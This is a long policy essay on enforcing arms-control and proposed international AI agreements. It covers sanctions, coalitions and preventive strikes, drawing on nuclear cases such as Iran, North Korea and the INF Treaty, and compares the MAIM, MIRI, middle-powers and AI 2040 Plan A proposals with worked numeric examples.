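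The case against the attacks is that the most dangerous material is unaccounted for and an enrichment plant may have survived. The attacks also gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer thought that Iran's leaders had not agreed to build one and that an attack could push them towards it. Debs and Monteiro likewise expected the programme to survive a limited strike and perhaps to intensify. The second round of attacks came only eight months after the first, which is also evidence that the first had not solved the problem, though the second round's targets suggest that it had wider aims than stopping a bomb.

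The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Whether they made an Iranian bomb less likely depends on where the uranium is and what Iran's new leaders want, and outsiders know neither. This uncertainty could itself lead to another attack. In Bas and Coe's model, a rival that gets no news about a programme grows more suspicious over time and may eventually attack for that reason alone.

### The proposal to sabotage bids for AI dominance

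*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any country that tries to dominate the world through AI already faces a similar threat. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could impose its will on the others, and losing control of one might destroy them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it was finished. Since every great power can expect this, none should try. The paper calls the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

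Sabotage could escalate through several steps:

- spying on a project's staff and communications
- secretly corrupting its data or training, so that the finished system performs badly
- openly attacking data centres or their power supply by computer
- bombing data centres or power plants
- threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think burying a project would not protect it. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

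"Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. It recommends that they make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. It also recommends keeping advanced chips away from governments and groups that might not respond rationally to threats.

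### Red lines, hidden targets and escalation

The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the danger appears, so the proposal has all the problems of preventive war.

It is hard for a government to decide when to use force against a rival's AI programme. AI systems improve in small steps, and no single step is as recognisable as a nuclear test. The same data centre might serve ordinary customers one month and train a superintelligence the next. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a government's spies flag 80 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the ordinary projects. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged projects would be real, so a government that acted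 on every flag would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time. If it needed to be 40 per cent sure before acting, it would never act, and its threat would not deter rivals.

Targets may also be hard to find or to destroy permanently. A large data centre is visible from space, but developers can divide work among several sites and copy a finished model's files. The researchers and their methods would survive the loss of a building. Sabotage might therefore delay a programme by months, where the strikes on nuclear plants caused delays of years, and rivals would have to keep repeating it. Secret sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. A state has to convince its rival that it can get into the rival's systems, but showing how would help the rival to shut it out.

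Attacking a programme also risks escalation. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. The United States decided against attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, before China had a bomb. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, concerns great powers that already have nuclear arsenals. A government whose data centres stopped working might not know whether it was facing limited sabotage or the start of a war, especially if its armed forces used the same computers.

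Supporters could answer that inspections would solve much of this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Debs and Monteiro's result also supports combining visible projects with a credible threat. But MAIM's appeal was that it would restrain states without lengthy treaty negotiations, and inspections good enough to identify a bid for dominance would probably require such negotiations. A threat of force could then enforce an agreement, as some draft AI treaties propose, but could not replace one.

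Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely, and note serious doubts that AI could give any country the power to overcome a nuclear-armed rival. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the danger by committing not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it became able to.

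American promises might prevent an attack even if a rival does not fully trust them. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI dominance is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The chance of all three is 10 per cent. If the rival puts the harm from losing its independence at 300 and the harm from a preventive war at 20, its expected loss from holding back is 30, so it attacks. If the promises lower the chance that the United States would use its dominance this way to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 18 and the rival holds back.

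Patell and Guest admit that such promises are hard to make credible. Penalties that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial to a government with overwhelming power, and a later administration might have different aims. Nuclear bargains have the same commitment problem, except that here the strongest state must convince the others it will keep its word.

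## Keeping the enforcing states together

Most ways of stopping a defector need several governments to act at once. Each would rather leave the burden to the others, because every state is safer once the defector stops, including those that did nothing to stop it.

Suppose ten states could each impose sanctions on a violator at a cost of 3. Each state that does so raises the chance that the violator gives in by 5 percentage points, and that outcome would be worth 20 to each of the ten. One state's sanctions are therefore worth only 1 to itself (5 per cent of 20), but 10 to the group. If all ten take part, each gains 7 after costs. But a state that leaves the sanctions to the other nine gains 9, so each is tempted to drop out.

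### How one large trading partner can cancel the effect of many

A real violator usually does much of its trade with one or two countries. Suppose trade with ten partners is worth 40 a year to a violator. The largest partner provides 22 of that and the other nine provide 2 each. The weapon is worth 25 a year to the violator.

| Who stops trading | Violator's yearly loss | Does it give up the weapon? |
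|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | Yes |
| The nine small partners | 18 | No |
| The nine small partners, but the large one replaces half the lost trade | 9 | No |
| The large partner and two small ones | 26 | Yes |

The violator's large trading partner is more tempted to keep trading as more states join the sanctions, because with fewer competitors it can charge the violator more and pay less for the violator's exports. Under the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, by contrast, each new member made it more costly to stay out of the treaty.

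The others can try to pay the large partner to stop trading with the violator. If it earns 6 a year from the trade and would gain only 4 from the violator giving up, it will keep trading unless the other nine together pay it slightly more than 2 a year. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, wealthy governments gave billions of dollars to Turkey, Egypt and other countries hurt by the crisis and the embargo. Money is less useful if the large partner wants the violator to survive for strategic reasons.

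### Paying an independent enforcer

Members could also pay a separate body to punish violators. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) found that agreements that need costly enforcement can have more members than agreements that don't.

Their model adds enforcement to the earlier example of a three-member coalition, in which each member gives up 5 to restrain itself and provides 2 to every state, including itself. A member that cheats in secret gains 3, because it keeps the 5 but loses the 2 it would have provided to itself. Suppose the enforcer can fine a cheat 12, and each unit a member pays buys a 10 per cent chance of auditing that member. A 25 per cent chance of an audit then costs each member 2.5 and makes the expected fine 3, which is just enough to deter cheating.

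Three members would now each receive 6 and spend 7.5, so the agreement needs a fourth.

| | Members comply without enforcement | Members pay for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 | 4 |
| Each member's gain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each outsider's gain | 6 | 8 |
| Total if there are ten states | 45 | 50 |
| Total if there are six states | 21 | 18 |

More states join because the agreement is no longer worthwhile for a smaller group. The members are worse off in this example, and the extra benefit goes to the free-riders.

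The result requires the fine to exceed the 3 that a cheat saves, since otherwise even certain detection would not deter cheating. It also requires enough states. If the largest possible fine were 4, each member would have to pay 7.5 for enforcement and the agreement would need seven members, so it could not form in a world of six. Audits must also be fairly accurate. Errors make enforcement more expensive, and if the chances of missing a violation and of making a false accusation add up to 100 per cent or more, no amount of auditing works.

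McEvoy and Stranlund warn that a larger group is harder to coordinate, and that members may resent how much outsiders gain. For weapons, a bigger problem is their assumption that a violator will pay its fine. They modelled their enforcer on the committee that oversaw the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. That committee could cut a violator's next emissions quota, but Canada, which was far over its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and it never faced the penalty.

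### Which states break sanctions and why

In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early studied 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. Most of the states that undercut the sanctions traded with the target for profit, while a few gave it aid for political reasons.

Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, is Early's main example of the profit motive. It lies across the Gulf from Iran, and its traders had supplied Iran with American goods for decades. The trade grew faster after the Emirates formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. In 2012, when Iran lost access to the SWIFT banking network, it sold gas to Turkey for lira and used the lira to buy gold. Couriers flew much of the gold to Dubai in their hand luggage. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

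Aid is rarer because it costs the giver money. Early expects it mainly from governments that have a strong political motive, money to spare and no profitable trade to offer instead. The Soviet Union met all three conditions when it supported Cuba.

*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Early, Cato Unbound, 2014) reports that when one state greatly expands its trade with the target, American sanctions are 30 per cent less likely to succeed that year. If sanctions had a 10 per cent chance of success each year, such trade every year would lower that to 7 per cent, and the chance of success within ten years would fall from 65 to 52 per cent. An increase of about $230 million in the foreign aid the target receives makes success in a given year about 9 per cent less likely.

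Early also found that close American allies, such as Canada, Japan and Britain, were far more likely than other countries to trade with the target in this way. Their companies can easily take over the business, and the United States government is reluctant to punish an ally.

*Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting* (Golub 2020) partly confirms this. It compares trade between the same pairs of countries in years with and without American sanctions, from 1950 to 2006. American allies did not behave unusually during the Cold War. From 1992, however, a defence pact with the United States was associated with 24 per cent more trade with the target in normal years and about 42 per cent more under sanctions, for a country that did 1 per cent of its trade with the target. The effect was strongest for exports to the target, and in one alternative analysis it appeared only there. This fits the profit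 motive, since American sanctions stop exports more often than imports.

In Golub's data, the target's allies did not come to its aid, and during the Cold War they traded less with it than usual once sanctions began. Both studies cover sanctions imposed for many reasons, so they are only a rough guide to weapons cases, but they suggest that a coalition should watch friendly trading centres as closely as the violator's allies.

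The United States can threaten to shut foreign companies out of its market if they trade with a sanctioned country. These "secondary sanctions" drove most large companies out of Iran after 2018, even though the European Union had told its companies to ignore them and European governments blamed Washington for breaking the nuclear deal.

### UN sanctions on North Korea

The UN Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between its first nuclear test in 2006 and the end of 2017, and China and Russia voted for all of them. The early ones mainly restricted trade in weapons and luxury goods. But the 2016 and 2017 resolutions banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped its fuel imports, and gave every country until December 2019 to send North Korean workers home.

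China's cooperation mattered most, because China accounts for more than nine tenths of North Korea's recorded trade. Chinese customs figures show that imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 per cent in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un asked for relief from most of the recent sanctions in return for closing facilities at Yongbyon. This suggests that the sanctions hurt, though they did not stop the weapons programme.

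The coalition split in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed new sanctions after North Korean missile tests. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and later became a major customer for North Korean weapons. Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine* cites an estimate by Western and Asian governments that North Korea has sent Russia at least nine million artillery and rocket rounds since 2023.

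In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. The sanctions remain in force, as Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office pointed out that May. Russia could not lift them alone, because that would take a new resolution, which other permanent members could veto. But the panel's mandate expired every year, so Russia could end it by blocking renewal. Governments could protect future monitors from such a veto by letting their mandate run until the Security Council votes to end it.

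Eleven states set up a replacement later that year, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team's September 2026 report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. North Korea keeps 80 to 90 per cent of their wages.

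China hosts an estimated 20,000 to 70,000 of these workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, while all other countries together host only about 600 to 1,300. As with the large trading partner, compliance by nearly every other state achieves little when two neighbours employ almost all the workers. The monitors say that about 10,000 new workers arrived in China in the year to January 2026 and that Russia disguises some of its workers as students.

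All eleven members of the monitoring team are parties to the dispute and support the sanctions. The figures come from their own governments and from public sources, some of which the team could not verify, but the team notified 35 countries in advance and printed replies that contained new information. North Korea calls the team illegal, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. The UN panel included Chinese and Russian experts, so its findings were harder to dismiss as one side's case.

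Other evidence supports the general picture, though not the exact numbers. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea's Forced Labor Reaching EU Supply Chains* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 workers in 40 countries, and describes interviews with 21 North Koreans on building sites in three Russian cities. A South Korean rights group says coal exports have also rebounded since the panel lost its mandate (Reuters, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The end of monitoring may have contributed, but China and Russia were already less willing to enforce the sanctions.

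### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

Enforcing states also have to agree on who has broken the rules. The NPT's 191 members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they customarily adopt a final document only by consensus. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all 191 accepting it would be 15 per cent.

The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to reach consensus by removing the most contentious passages. The final draft dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the safety of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently because Russia objected, according to the Arms Control Association. The five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

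On the last day, only the paragraph on Iran was still disputed. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made either Iran or the United States block it in public, but chose not to. The United States then proposed adopting only the section on improving future reviews, but Russia and China opposed this, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

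Iran was the main obstacle but perhaps not the only one. Viet said more than one section had raised difficulties, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have prevented agreement on the document anyway. Each of the two previous conferences also failed over one regional dispute. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over Zaporizhzhia.

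The conference's failure to agree on a final document is weak evidence about whether members are complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The failure changed none of their legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief stressed afterwards. Agreement can be just as uninformative. The 2000 conference adopted a final document by consensus, and North Korea left the treaty less than three years later.

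Elbahtimy thinks it is a mistake to take comfort from this, because treaties depend on political authority as well as legal force. The argument is most convincing for enforcement, since governments that cannot agree on one paragraph about Iran will struggle to agree on penalties. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. That would make agreement easier, but many of the hardest cases of non-compliance are regional.

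Voting can also keep a single objector from blocking a decision. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons. But a vote can't make the losing side cooperate, and Russia continued to support Syria.

### A violator too powerful to punish

Some violators can block action against themselves and are too strong for the others to coerce. Russia was in this position when it broke the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, and inspections ended in 2001.

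In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia at first denied the missile existed and later said its range was just under the limit. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, partly because American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland used a launcher that could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the sites lacked the equipment to fire them. NATO's members all accepted the American finding against Russia, though much of the evidence remained secret.

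The United States tried talks, then imposed sanctions on two Russian companies and began research, which the treaty allowed, on a missile of its own. None of this changed Russia's behaviour. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the next day, and the treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same type of launcher that Russia had complained about.

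The US withdrawal did little to punish Russia, which already had its missile and no longer had to hide it or limit how many it built. But the United States had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. This made the threat to withdraw credible, but it also gave Russia less reason to think that complying again would save the treaty.

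### The choices that remain

Members that can't force a violator to comply can respond proportionately, suspend part of the agreement, withdraw from it or tolerate the breach. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to the other members when everyone complies and 7 a year when one powerful member breaks a rule.

In a proportionate response, members withdraw something comparable and offer to restore it if the violator complies again. If the other members lose 1 unit of benefit a year for two years by responding, and success would restore 3 lost units a year for the following eight, the response is worth trying when its chance of working is above about 8 per cent. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States stopped sharing some data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but kept to the limits on warheads and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned. Russia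 did not return before the treaty expired in February 2026. With some technologies, members should restrict trade or access to technology rather than respond in kind, since answering a secret pathogen programme with another one would add to the danger.

Suspension goes further but leaves the treaty in place. International law lets a state suspend a two-party treaty, in whole or in part, after a serious breach by the other side. In a larger treaty, the other members can agree to suspend it only towards the violator and stay bound to each other. Such selective suspension works badly for a ban on building a weapon, because a weapon built to counter the violator could also be used against the other members.

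A state that leaves gives up the remaining 7 a year, so leaving makes sense only if it values freedom from the rules more than that. One member may do so when the others do not. Several European governments agreed that Russia had broken the INF Treaty but regretted the treaty's end, because the missiles it had banned could reach them but not the continental United States.

Tolerating the breach keeps the 7 a year, with no loss at first. It is a reasonable choice if the breach is small and unlikely to spread. But if it leads even one more member to break the rules, at a further loss of 3 a year, the others would have done better to choose the proportionate response. Members that tolerate a breach can at least object to it formally, so that the violator cannot later treat their silence as consent.

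## Applying these steps to an agreement on advanced AI

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would, and each has to deal with countries that don't sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

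### MIRI's draft: a halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other powerful states could later join.

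Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computing.

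MIRI has explained separately how the draft treats countries that don't join. They could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. If any country, member or not, moved credibly towards superintelligence, the others would first impose sanctions, then attack its computers, then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases, they could destroy the project.

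Members have to monitor even harmless states outside the agreement. Suppose there are 100 states, monitoring each outsider costs one unit a year, and members split the bill equally. Each member would pay 9 units if there were 10 members, 1 unit if there were 50, and about 0.1 units if there were 90. Joining is therefore least attractive at the start, and MIRI hopes that the United States and China would bear most of the early cost.

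A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters and anything else useful for building superintelligence. This is meant to stop a state from preparing to build superintelligence while it is a member and then leaving. But the state still has its chips when it gives notice, and if it refuses to disable them, the other members can only make the threats they would use against any holdout.

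*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only members own such chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though members could ban that too, according to the commentary in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*.

### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

The middle-powers proposal is for countries that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor persuade the leaders to stop. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. According to Anderson and colleagues, the United States and China together produced about 35 per cent of world output in 2021, so a coalition without them would need a little under a third of the remaining output to meet the GDP threshold.

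Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research grew more dangerous, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, then complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Inspections would follow a system such as MIRI's.

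The 20 per cent clause keeps the first members from having to confront a superpower alone, but the coalition would still be weak when it took effect. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, when outsiders retaliate, a state gains by joining only after more than half of the others have. That result assumes identical states, but a few members could make a large difference to an AI agreement. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make the chipmaking machines, processors and memory that every leading developer needs, but all three depend on the United States for their defence.

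The proposal's designers accept that it has to start early, because a superpower that believed it was close to winning permanently might put up with even complete isolation for a few years.

### Plan A: a controlled scale-up

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, described it to Lawfare in August 2026 as a gradual, controlled scale-up with pauses at certain points, though people often call it a pause.

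According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments begin by declaring their computing infrastructure and stopping all training while they negotiate. They then take joint control of new chips and inspect each other's data centres. When training resumes, companies must publish their research, including how they train each model. In the mid-2030s everyone stops again when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and uses that AI to work out how to make stronger AI safe.

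Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives other countries a minor part as observers with hardly any vote. They follow the rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. The writer considers even this arrangement optional, because no other country could do much with AI by itself. Kokotajlo takes other countries more seriously. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Luisa Rodriguez's interview with him, write that the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

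Plan A also includes safeguards in case the deal collapses. The world would keep building data centres under the deal, so any race that followed its collapse would be faster than the earlier one. Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times as much compute would make research about ten times as fast, in which case a year's progress would take about five weeks. Each side would therefore have switches that could destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them.

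| | MIRI's draft | Middle-powers proposal | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | United States and China | States with 20% of world GDP and population | United States and China |
| What outsiders lose | Chips and AI exports, then wider trade | AI trade, then all trade | Chips and a share of the benefits |
| What joiners gain | Shared compute and help with costs | Free trade with members | Access to AI, data centres and wealth |
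| Last resort | Destroying a dangerous project | Force in self-defence | Destroying the new data centres |

### A holdout with chips and a protector

Suppose a mid-sized country refuses to join. It has 20,000 H100s and good researchers, and it values its AI programme at 25 a year. Its trade is worth 40 a year, including 22 with a great power that also protects it.

Suppose that under MIRI's draft the country would also lose access to shared compute worth 6. If its protector is the United States or China and enforces the agreement, the country would lose 46 by staying out, so it joins. If its protector is a great power outside the agreement, or a founder that quietly keeps trading with its ally, the country would lose only 24, so it stays out.

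Under the middle-powers proposal, the protector may well be one of the superpowers the coalition wants to restrain. If the first members account for 8 of the country's trade, they can threaten a loss of only 8, far short of 25. Even if every country except the protector joined, the loss would be only 18. The coalition can therefore win over this holdout only after it has won over the protector.

Plan A relies more on rewards. If access to AI and a share of the wealth were worth 30 a year to the country, it would join regardless of what its protector thought. If they were worth 10, it would stay out, and Plan A would depend on the country having too few chips to matter.

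The chips determine how long other governments have to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous system with today's methods takes 10^27 operations, and that those governments need a year to agree on a response and carry it out.

| What the country has | Time to finish training |
|---|---|
| 20,000 chips and today's methods | 4 years |
| 5,000 chips, after others disable the rest | 16 years |
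| 100,000 chips, with 80,000 from its protector | Under 10 months |
| 20,000 chips and methods ten times as efficient | 5 months |
| 100,000 chips and the better methods | 4 weeks |

These times don't include the experiments that would have to come first, which also need chips. They hold only if the chips keep working. MIRI points out that if an outsider can't buy more chips, its stock wears out and goes out of date.

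If the holdout has only today's methods and no outside help, the others have plenty of time. They lose that time if the holdout's protector sends more chips or if methods improve tenfold. MIRI's draft addresses both dangers, provided the protector is a member that keeps its word, because members would control chip sales and ban the research that improves methods.

Plan A controls the chips but publishes the research, so the holdout would get the better methods too. To limit this, the two governments would try to get most of their progress from larger training runs, which a country with few chips can't copy. They would also keep the weights of the most advanced models secret. The middle-powers coalition can't keep chips or methods from the holdout while the holdout's protector stays outside, since the protector can supply both.

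In all three designs, the outcome depends more on the protector than on the holdout. The next most important factors are how many chips the holdout already has and how quickly methods improve.

### Picking off members one by one

A superpower could try to break up a middle-powers coalition by threatening its members separately. Suppose each of ten members gains 3 a year from belonging, and the superpower threatens one of them with a loss of 10. The other nine can keep it in by paying slightly more than 7 between them, or about 0.8 each. If the superpower threatens three members with the same loss at once, the remaining seven would have to pay more than 21, which is more than their combined gain.

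The proposal addresses this by having members impose penalties together, so that a superpower would have to retaliate against all of them. That helps with trade but not much with defence, because no group of middle powers could easily replace the American forces in South Korea.

The two designs led by superpowers have a milder version of this problem. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others would bargain for exemptions, technology and security guarantees, and that Plan A wrongly assumes these conflicts won't arise when it claims worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". Friedman seems right, since the NPT's sponsors also had to make separate deals with the states that had the most to lose.

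### Better methods and researchers who leave

Limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take less than 10^24 after a little over six years. It would then fall below MIRI's upper limit, and somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a run lasting about five years.

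MIRI answers that its ban on research would slow this progress, and that a country with little compute would need many years to make up the difference. The inspection body could also change the limits immediately in an emergency. Astral Codex Ten concedes that an agreement between distrustful states becomes impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous system. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. In Gan's model, too, a pause gets harder to protect as compute grows.

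Researchers can also move to a country outside the agreement. MIRI's draft would bar members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere in the world, and violators would risk arrest. The draft would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

The payments are probably the more useful of the two, because a holdout that wants a researcher's skills is unlikely to hand them over. A. Q. Khan's career suggests how much one well-placed person can take to another country. Under Plan A, a departing researcher would have fewer secrets to take, but only because the information would already be public.

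### Whether China would exploit the rules

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American companies would largely obey a treaty because American courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it in secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can secretly violate a treaty that has no inspectors.

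All three designs provide for inspection. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent for a secret project. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, that project would need about eight years to make the progress that a project with all the chips would make in one. The AI Futures Project's own analysis puts the time a secret effort would need at more than a decade. But Kokotajlo's rule is a guess. If ten times the compute only doubled the speed of research, the secret project would need about three and a half years to make the same progress.

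Much of the inspection technology doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one or two years to prepare, while Friedman notes that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, essential work has not started or is behind schedule.

China has its own reasons to doubt that the United States would stay in an agreement, since it left the Iran deal while Iran was still complying. Inspectors can catch a violation, but as Friedman says, they can't give a government a reason to stay in once its interests change. Friedman reports the AI Futures Project's own estimate that Plan A would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

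There may also be no terms that both the American and Chinese governments would accept. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, which should appeal to Beijing but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes critics who think China would accept equality but never an American lead, while the United States would insist on leading. Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible until governments made them. That is true, but we remember those agreements better than the ones that looked impossible and never happened.

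### Whether enforcement could start a war

An attack on the holdout's data centres might draw its protector into a war. Suppose the attack would cut the chance that the country builds a catastrophic system from 10 to 2 per cent, and that such a system would do 1,000 units of harm. The attack would then prevent an expected 80 units of harm. If it also carried a 5 per cent chance of a great-power war that would do 2,000 units of harm, it would add an expected 100 and wouldn't be worth it. If the protector had agreed to the rules in advance and the chance of war were 1 per cent, the attack would add only 20.

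MIRI considers superintelligence worse than nuclear war. If superintelligence would do 10,000 units of harm, the attack would prevent an expected 800 units, and even the 5 per cent risk of war would look acceptable. As with Iraq in 2003, a government's decision to attack could depend more on how bad it thinks the weapon is than on the evidence that anyone is building it. Allies that disagreed about how bad superintelligence is would also disagree about when to attack, which is a particular danger for a middle-powers coalition that has promised to act in unison.

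Plan A's switches are meant to make war less likely by letting two frightened governments destroy the new data centres without firing missiles. Kokotajlo calls this a last resort. Friedman replies that a government might be tempted to seize or destroy vulnerable data centres first, perhaps on a false alarm. Unlike a nuclear force that can survive an attack, these data centres would not give their owners time to wait. Owners who destroyed their data centres would also destroy a large part of their own economies, so each might doubt that the other would do it.

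### Where the nuclear comparison helps and where it fails

Nuclear history is a good guide to several parts of the problem. With AI, as with nuclear weapons, a few suppliers control equipment that is hard to copy, inspectors can visit large sites more easily than they can find small ones, and holdouts with powerful friends are hard to coerce. Kokotajlo also sees a nuclear precedent for the leading power restraining itself to get a deal.

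MIRI draws a more hopeful lesson than the record supports. It cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with a state that pursues a forbidden technology. But North Korea built its bombs despite crippling sanctions, and after two rounds of attacks on Iran, nobody outside the country can account for its uranium. MIRI also hopes for at least as much participation as the NPT has. Four of the five states outside that treaty have nuclear weapons, and MIRI believes a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Its case therefore depends on keeping chips away from outsiders, and the NPT's members only partly succeeded in doing the same with nuclear equipment.

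AI could also advance much faster than a nuclear weapons program. North Korea tested a bomb more than three years after it announced it was leaving the NPT. On Plan A's default path, AI goes from outperforming the best human experts to superintelligence in two months. A coalition that needs a year to respond would have to act long before superintelligence, on much weaker evidence.

Most countries gave up little income by forgoing nuclear weapons, and many gained access to nuclear power. A halt to AI progress would cost companies and their investors a great deal, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI expects companies to lobby against joining, especially if rivals outside the agreement could undercut them.

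Software is also easy to copy. A state could steal a complete copy of a finished model, whereas a theft of enriched uranium yields only what the thief can carry. With a stolen model, the holdout in the example would skip the training run, and the years in the table would no longer apply. It would still need chips to run the model, so chip controls would help, though less than they do against a country that has to train its own.

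The largest difference from the NPT is in who might defect. The NPT let five states keep their weapons, including the two that did most to enforce it. A halt to advanced AI would restrict the United States and China most, and no stronger state could force either to comply. If one defected, the other members would have the same unattractive choices that NATO had when Russia broke the INF Treaty.

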